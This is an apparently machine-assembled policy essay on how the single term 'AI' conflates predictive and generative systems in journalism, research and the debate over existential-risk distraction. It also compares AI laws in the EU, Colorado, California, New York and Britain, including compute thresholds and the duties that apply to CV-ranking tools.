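An AI's success can also mislead people. Marginal Revolution's *How badly do humans misjudge AIs?* (2024) quotes the abstract of a study in which people assumed that tasks hard for humans are also hard for AI, so they inferred too much when an AI succeeded at a difficult one. Someone who reasons this way might see an AI solve a hard mathematics problem and expect it to handle parole decisions, which officials make every day. That would be the transfer of confidence critics have in mind, but the study didn't compare beliefs about different kinds of AI.

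### Errors in journalism and research

Kapoor and Narayanan (2022) made the original complaint about the press two months before ChatGPT's release, listing common faults in news stories in *A checklist of eighteen pitfalls in AI journalism*. Their introductory post, *Eighteen pitfalls to beware of in AI journalism*, describes their analysis of more than 50 articles from The New York Times, CNN, the Financial Times, TechCrunch and VentureBeat. Journalists illustrated stories about software with pictures of robots, treated company spokespeople as neutral experts, and left the limitations until the end. The checklist also cites a Bloomberg report that credited a crime-forecasting algorithm with "90% accuracy" without explaining what the figure meant.

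The 18 pitfalls don't include mixing up different kinds of AI, but one of the examples involves something similar. In 2019 The New York Times published a feature about Bakpax, a product that graded homework. The reporter wrote that studies had found that students using machine-learning systems outperformed students with human tutors, but the study cited in the article never mentions machine learning. According to Kapoor and Narayanan, Bakpax itself only compared students' answers with correct answers that someone had entered. The reporter had credited one technology with another's results, as the customers do in the vehicle story.

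Another pitfall is comparing AI uncritically with electricity, a comparison that Narayanan and Kapoor later defended at length.

The checklist only gives examples, so it can't show how common these errors are. To measure how often journalists mix kinds of AI, researchers would need to sample articles and record which system each one describes and which system its evidence comes from.

Rystrøm, Schmitz and colleagues (2026), in *A Technical Typology of AI Systems in Public Administration*, did something similar for academic research on AI in government. They coded 91 highly cited papers published between 2019 and 2025, sorting the systems in them into five types: hand-written rules, learned models that experts can inspect, learned models that they can't, general-purpose models, and agents that act on their own over many steps.

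In 55 percent of the papers, readers couldn't tell which type of system the researchers had studied. In 31 percent, the researchers justified their work by discussing one type but studied another. In 41 percent, they drew at least one conclusion that went beyond the type they had studied, in a way that mattered for the conclusion's validity or for policy. These rates didn't change significantly over time.

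In many of the errors that Rystrøm and colleagues describe, researchers applied lessons from older predictive systems to AI in general, including language models. For example, a common claim is that governments need large amounts of good data before they can adopt AI. That is true of an agency that trains its own risk model, but an agency that buys access to a language model may need no training data. Critics of the single word "AI" usually worry about the reverse, that people will apply lessons from generative AI to predictive systems.

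The 41 percent figure includes any paper with even one overbroad conclusion, and the second coder, who reviewed the first coder's judgments, could remove a finding but not add one. The five types also don't match the division between predictive and generative AI. A child-welfare score in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, and a résumé screener that Amazon abandoned are both predictive, but they belong to different types because experts can inspect only the first. Some of the errors may therefore involve two predictive systems rather than a predictive and a generative one. Even so, specialists wrote these papers and had time to describe what they studied, and reporters on a deadline are probably not more precise.

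### Does talk of frontier AI crowd out present harms?

Kapoor and Narayanan ended their 2022 post with a separate complaint, that stories about AI wiping out humanity overshadow problems such as bias and tools that don't work. The complaint became common in 2023. A *Nature* editorial urged people to stop talking about an AI doomsday. *Big bang, low bar*, an essay on how institutions assess risk, quotes the editorial and disputes it.

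Civil rights groups made the case most prominently in an open letter to the British prime minister, Rishi Sunak, just before his AI Safety Summit. Cantwell-Corn (2023), in *AI Summit is dominated by Big Tech and a "missed opportunity"*, reports that the letter was released on 30 October with more than 100 signatories. They included Amnesty International, Liberty, several trade union federations and the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the technology industry. In the full text, published by Britain's trade union federation, the TUC, the signatories object that the summit focused on remote risks from frontier systems while the companies building those systems helped to shape the rules. They wanted attention for people "fired from your job by algorithm", for loan applicants profiled unfairly by lenders, and for the targets of face surveillance and "discredited predictive policing".

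Almost all of these examples involve predictive AI or surveillance. The signatories thought ministers had the wrong priorities and had invited the wrong people, but didn't accuse them of confusing such systems with frontier models. They also benefited from using the same broad word as the government. They could ask why a summit on "AI safety" left out AI that gets people fired, whereas the organisers of a summit on "language model safety" could have replied that hiring software was off topic. Langer and colleagues make a similar point about the European Commission's *Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI*, which they suspect would have attracted less interest as guidelines for "Trustworthy Computer Programs".

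*Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) considers one version of the claim that fear of extinction distracts people from the harms AI already causes. In this version, talk of extinction increases hype and investment, which then distract people from those harms. Both causal steps are open to doubt. ChatGPT could have caused both the investment and the fear, and investors' enthusiasm for AI doesn't necessarily make anyone ignore its faults. The paper does accept that executives who resist regulation while promoting self-regulation could distract from present harms.

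Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested the effect on ordinary people in three survey experiments in 2024, with 10,800 participants (9,300 in the United States and 1,500 in Britain). Participants in the treatment groups read five headlines with short introductions about AI as a threat to humanity, about its immediate harms, or about its benefits, while a control group read none. The researchers had ChatGPT rewrite real news items in the style of The New York Times so that the texts would differ between groups in content but not in style. Participants then rated whether AI could cause various outcomes, how likely these were within ten years, and how much they would matter.

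As intended, the extinction headlines raised participants' ratings of AI's capacity to cause a catastrophe, by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first experiment and 0.25 in the third. They did not consistently reduce concern about immediate harms such as bias, misinformation and job losses. In the first experiment, they raised ratings of AI's capacity to cause such harms by 0.18 points. In every group of the third experiment, participants considered AI more likely to cause immediate harms than catastrophes.

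In the second experiment, however, people who had read about extinction rated the impact of immediate harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale. This difference just missed statistical significance after a correction for the number of hypotheses, and the estimate was slightly positive in the larger third experiment. Hoes told the University of Zurich that discussion of long-term risks does "not automatically" come at the expense of present problems, which describes the evidence better than the article's title does.

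The experiments also don't isolate predictive AI. "Immediate harms" included both biased decisions and misinformation, which people may associate mainly with chatbots and image generators. Someone could remain worried about immediate harms as a whole while thinking less about bail scores.

More importantly, a person can rate two risks as equally serious, but front-page space and legislative hearings are limited. If frontier AI fills both, predictive risk scores will get less attention even if voters care about them as much as before. The experiment couldn't detect this because researchers, rather than editors, chose which headlines people saw. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review of research on how people attribute human qualities to AI, accordingly treats the result as evidence against distraction in individuals and leaves open what happens to funding,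 expertise and regulators' attention.

Limited time doesn't prove that attention to frontier AI crowds out attention to other kinds, either. A hearing on frontier AI might replace one on farm subsidies, or prompt a legislator to ask about hiring software as well. To find out, researchers would have to count news stories, hearings and grants for each kind of AI before and after the extinction warnings of 2023. They would also have to separate the effect of those warnings from that of ChatGPT, which had made AI a much bigger subject only months earlier.

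## How laws in Europe, the United States and Britain divide AI

Even if legislators use the word "AI" loosely, a law has to specify which systems it covers and who must do what. The main AI laws in Europe and the United States mostly define AI broadly, or avoid the word, and attach duties to particular uses, such as hiring, or to particular types of model, such as those trained with an enormous amount of computation.

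### One definition and two sets of rules in the EU

The European Union's AI Act, which entered into force in August 2024, has a single definition of an AI system. Article 3 defines it as a machine-based system that infers from its inputs how to generate outputs "such as predictions, content, recommendations, or decisions". A bail score, a chatbot and a moderation filter could all qualify.

Qualifying as an AI system triggers few duties by itself, because the Act sets most duties by use. According to the European Commission's answers to common questions, the Act bans a few practices, including social scoring and predicting crimes solely from a person's profile. It sets detailed requirements for "high-risk" uses in areas such as employment, education and law enforcement. Chatbots must disclose that they are machines. Most other systems face no specific requirements. When the Commission proposed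 the Act, it estimated that such systems would make up 85 percent of all AI systems.

The definition matters most for systems simple enough to fall outside it. The European Commission's *Commission Guidelines on the definition of an artificial intelligence system* (2025), which aren't binding, exclude systems whose performance a basic statistical rule could match. Since a formula with two inputs predicted reoffending nearly as well as COMPAS, the vendor of a simple risk score could argue that its product isn't AI, even though the defendant would need protection just as much.

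The European Commission's original 2021 proposal had no chapter on general-purpose models, which can competently perform many different tasks and so have no single use for a law to classify. Legislators added one after ChatGPT appeared in late 2022. Under a rough test in the Commission's *General FAQ*, a model is general-purpose if it can generate language, images or video and its training took more than 10^23 arithmetic operations.

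The strictest duties in that chapter apply to models with "systemic risk". Under *Article 51*, the law presumes that a model poses such risk if its training took more than 10^25 operations. The European Commission describes this threshold as a way to capture the most advanced models. It can also designate a model below the threshold because of its capabilities or impact, and change the threshold as technology improves.

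### Who has to do what when a machine ranks CVs

Suppose a software company sells a product that ranks job applicants by their CVs. The product runs on a general-purpose model from an AI laboratory, and a hospital uses it to choose whom to interview. The Act gives each of the three different duties:

| Who | Main duties | When they apply |
|---|---|---|
| Laboratory | Document the model, tell companies that build on it what it can and can't do, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training content. Above 10^25 operations, also notify the Commission and reduce systemic risks. | Since August 2025, or from August 2027 for models already on the market by then |
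| Software company | Manage risks, check the quality of the data, keep logs, make human oversight possible, register the product and supply instructions | From December 2027 |
| Hospital | Follow the instructions, assign competent people to oversee the product and tell applicants about it | From December 2027 |

The laboratory doesn't have to show that its model ranks nurses fairly, which it could hardly do for every job and product. The software company has to manage that risk because it chose that use for the model. If the hospital skips the software company and asks a general chatbot to rank the applicants, it may take on the software company's duties as well. Wang, Selbst and colleagues (2026) point out in *Distinguishing Task-Specific and General-Purpose AI in Regulation* that the Act treats a user who changes a system's purpose as its provider.

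In December 2026, only the laboratory has to meet the duties in the table. The software company and the hospital expected theirs to begin on 2 August 2026. An amendment known as the AI Omnibus, which entered into force six days before that, moved the date to 2 December 2027, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*. The National Law Review lists education, credit assessment and law enforcement among the other uses with the same extension. The duties for high-risk AI inside products such as medical devices begin in August 2028.

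The Act's other main parts do apply. The bans on social scoring and similar practices took effect in February 2025. Data Protection Report's *The EU AI Act* (2026) notes that companies must still take steps to help their staff understand AI. Providers have had to mark AI-generated content since 2 December 2026, a deadline that the Portuguese law firm VdA says had itself been postponed. On the same day, according to the Slovenian regulator AKOS, the EU banned systems that generate child sexual abuse material or intimate images of people without their consent.

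The EU already applies its rules on generative AI, but most of its rules on predictive AI won't apply for another year. The Commission explained the delay by saying that the technical standards companies would use to comply weren't ready, whereas makers of general-purpose models could rely on a code of practice. It also wanted to reduce costs for businesses. The delay therefore doesn't necessarily show that frontier AI has pushed older concerns aside.

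The hospital's applicants have some protection in the meantime. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation, which has applied since 2018, restricts fully automated decisions that have serious effects on people, whether or not the system making them counts as AI.

### Why rules for one kind can fail for the other

Regulators can't test uses and models in the same way, which Wang and colleagues give as a practical reason for separating them. An auditor can use past borrowers' records to test a model that predicts loan defaults and check whether its errors fall more heavily on one group. Another auditor with the same records should get the same answer. A general-purpose model has no single task to test, and its behaviour changes with the instructions and extra training that each customer adds, so a bias audit of the model alone would reveal little about a particular product.

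Disclosure rules have a similar problem. New Mexico's HB 60, which covers AI in general, would require disclosure of the sources of a system's data and the "factors in the data" behind its outputs. A lender can list the factors in its credit model, but no short list of factors explains a language model's answer, which draws on billions of learned numbers. Rules for general-purpose models can also fail to cover predictive AI at all, because a bail score simple enough to work out on paper falls far below a threshold of 10^25 operations.

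Wang and colleagues also criticise New York's A6453-B, the bill that became the state's RAISE Act. The bill defines AI as something that makes predictions, recommendations or decisions, but then addresses the theft of model weights (the numbers a model learns in training), which is a worry about generative systems. The definition is clumsy but probably did little harm, since the bill's duties applied only to frontier models, which it defined separately. The broad definition in the New Mexico bill is a bigger problem because it determines who has to comply.

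They generally advise regulating applications and consequences, and using technical measures such as computation only when that is impractical, the risk is severe and plausible, and the benefits outweigh the harm. Help with building a biological weapon arguably meets these conditions. A state can require an employer to explain a rejection, but a terrorist won't comply with such rules, so the state has to regulate the company that makes the model.

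### Colorado stops regulating "AI"

Colorado's SB 24-205 (2024) was the first broad state law on AI in the United States. It required developers and users of high-risk systems to take reasonable care to prevent algorithmic discrimination. A system was high-risk if it made, or was a substantial factor in making, a consequential decision, such as whether someone got a job, a loan or a place to live.

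The law never took effect. Legislators postponed it from February to June 2026 (Lowenstein Sandler, *Colorado's AI Landscape*). In April 2026 Elon Musk's company xAI sued to block it, and the Justice Department moved to join the suit. Axios' *Justice Department joins xAI challenge to Colorado AI law* (2026) reports that the department had never intervened in a case against a state's AI rules until then. Colorado's attorney general said he wouldn't enforce the law that summer. On 14 May Governor Jared Polis signed a replacement, SB 26-189, which takes effect on 1 January 2027.

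Goodwin's *Colorado Enacts Law Repealing and Replacing Landmark Colorado AI Act* (2026) highlights that the new law regulates "automated decision-making technology" instead of artificial intelligence. The Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* (2026) defines this as technology that processes personal data and uses computation to produce a score, ranking, prediction or other information for a decision about an individual. The law applies when the technology materially influences a decision in education, employment, housing, lending, insurance, health care or essential government services. The list doesn't mention bail or sentencing, so a score like COMPAS appears to fall outside it. The law explicitly exempts content moderation.

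In Colorado, the software company in the CV example would have to tell employers about its product's intended uses, training data and limitations. The employer would have to tell applicants that it uses the product and, within 30 days of rejecting someone, explain the product's role in plain language. The applicant could correct factual errors in the data, but not the score, and could ask for a human to reconsider, but only "to the extent commercially reasonable". The laboratory would have no duties unless it had designed or marketed its model for such decisions.

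Colorado's law exempts an ordinary chatbot if nobody markets or configures it for consequential decisions and its terms of use forbid using it for them. The law also exempts a tool used solely to summarise information for human review. That exemption could mean the law doesn't cover some of the uses recruiters have described, in which a summary influences who gets hired. Colorado passed a separate law for conversational AI in the same year.

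Colorado's new AI law covers only consequential decisions. DLA Piper's *Colorado pulls back on AI regulation* (2026) presents this as a narrowing, but the 2024 law had the same focus, and the more important change is in the duties. ArentFox Schiff's *Colorado Replaces Its Landmark AI Act With New Framework* reports that legislators dropped the duty of reasonable care and the annual impact assessments. Only the attorney general can enforce the new law, with penalties of up to $20,000 per violation. Until 2030, the attorney general must give companies 60 days to fix any violation that can be fixed, according to the Colorado General Assembly's *Automated Decision-Making Technology* (2026).

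In *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act* (Crenshaw, 2026), the US Chamber of Commerce asked for at least twelve more months after the state publishes its final rules. EPIC, a privacy group, and two other consumer organisations asked for stronger rules.

### The frontier laws and the 10^26 threshold

California regulates both kinds of AI, but separately. Its privacy rules on automated decisions take effect on the same day as Colorado's law. Zweifel-Keegan (2026), in *A view from DC*, explains that California's rules apply only when a tool substantially replaces human decision-making, whereas Colorado's law also covers tools that assist a person. California's frontier law, SB 53, took effect a year earlier and applies to companies that train general-purpose models with more than 10^26 operations. The legislature was worried about catastrophes,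 such as a model helping to make a biological weapon, and the law does not address decisions about individuals.

New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 follow the same approach. The table draws on The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026) and, for Illinois, on Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026):

| Law | What triggers it | Main requirements | In force from |
|---|---|---|---|
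| Colorado SB 26-189 | A tool materially influences a consequential decision | Notice, explanation and possible human review | January 2027 |
| California's automated-decision rules | A tool substantially replaces human judgment in a significant decision | Notice, access to information, and an opt-out or appeal | January 2027 |
| California SB 53 | Training above 10^26 operations; the main duties also require revenue above $500 million | A published safety framework and incident reports within 15 days | January 2026 |
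| New York RAISE Act | The same computation and revenue tests | A published safety framework and incident reports within 72 hours | January 2027 |
| Illinois SB 315 | A large frontier developer | Independent audits every year from 2028 | January 2027 |

The Colorado law and SB 53 show that legislators distinguish between kinds of AI. The Colorado law could apply to a hiring tool at a company of any size, while SB 53 could apply to a frontier model before anyone had used it.

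The frontier laws have a different weakness. On 4 December 2026, Kaplan wrote that most of the Claude models Anthropic had released that year, including some that advanced the frontier, used less than 10^26 operations in training. *backslashN's Shortform* (2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, adds that according to a later clarification the count includes reinforcement learning, so it isn't low just because that stage was left out.

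SB 53 covers Anthropic as a frontier developer if even one of its models exceeds the law's computation threshold. A commenter on the post thought its largest models probably do. But some duties, such as publishing a report on each new frontier model, don't apply to models below the threshold, however capable they are. A rival that kept all its models below the threshold would avoid the law entirely. Computation, like pretraining loss, is an incomplete measure of capability.

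The EU is less exposed to this problem because its threshold is ten times lower and the Commission can designate a powerful model that falls below it. California's threshold is in the statute, so changing it requires new legislation. Computation is still useful as a first filter because a developer can estimate it before training begins, when nobody can yet test the model. But as training becomes more efficient, a state that relies on computation alone will miss more of the models it was worried about.

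### Washington and London

US federal policy has shifted from automated decisions towards frontier models. The White House's 2022 *Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights* set out non-binding expectations for automated systems in every sector, including notice, explanation and protection from discrimination. President Biden's executive order of October 2023 covered both automated decisions and frontier models, and required companies to report training runs above 10^26 operations. President Trump revoked it in January 2025. His own order of June 2026 concerns only the most capable models. According to Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026), the order called for a voluntary arrangement giving the government access to models up to 30 days before release. The Commerce Department then used export controls to make Anthropic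 withdraw two models for several weeks. Older federal laws on credit and discrimination still apply to lenders and employers, whatever software they use.

Britain began by regulating uses of AI. In a March 2023 white paper, the government proposed no new AI law and asked existing regulators, such as those for medicines and finance, to apply five common principles in their own sectors. That November it hosted the frontier AI summit that prompted the civil rights groups' open letter, and it founded an institute to test advanced models. Ministers promised in 2024 to legislate for the most powerful models but had introduced no bill by the end of 2025. The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 made it easier for organisations to make significant decisions about people without human involvement, as long as those affected can contest the result.

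### Why protections against automated decisions lost ground

Colorado weakened its protections, the EU postponed its own, and Britain relaxed an existing restriction. The causes are easiest to trace in Colorado, where businesses objected to the 2024 law from the start. Byte Back (2026) lists their complaints as the law's broad scope, the burden on companies adopting AI, and uncertainty about how to comply. The first complaint is partly about the definition of AI, but replacing "AI" with "automated decisions" and keeping the same duties would have cost employers nearly as much. Even the law's sponsor, Robert Rodriguez, later called it "pretty aggressive" (CBS News, *Colorado governor signs new AI regulation bill to replace 2024 law*, 2026).

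Using the word "AI" for both predictive and generative systems may have mattered more in the lawsuit over Colorado's 2024 law. According to LexisNexis' *Trump Administration's Challenge to CO's AI Law & More* (2026), xAI, which makes the chatbot Grok, argued that an AI model is a protected form of expression. That argument suits a chatbot's answers better than a tenant's risk score, but the law's definition of AI covered both. The Trump administration's broader campaign against state laws also failed to separate the two kinds of AI. Cooper, Weaver and colleagues (2026), in *DOJ Joins xAI in Lawsuit Challenging Colorado AI Act*, trace the campaign to a fear that state rules could stop the country from winning the AI race, but requiring a landlord to explain a refusal has little to do with who builds the best frontier model.

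In court, however, the Justice Department argued that Colorado violated the Constitution's guarantee of equal protection by requiring companies to prevent unintended disparities between groups such as races and sexes. That argument would apply equally to a formula on paper. Colorado's legislators had also been trying to revise the law for almost two years before xAI sued. Business opposition and the dispute over discrimination therefore explain the retreat better than confusion between kinds of AI does.

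Attention to frontier models did not stop California from regulating automated decisions either. In September 2025, the state gave final approval to its automated-decision rules and enacted SB 53, its frontier-model law, within days of each other. Doing both was easier for California because its dedicated privacy agency wrote the rules while the legislature worked on SB 53. In Colorado, the attorney general's office has to write the rules for automated decisions and chatbots at the same time.
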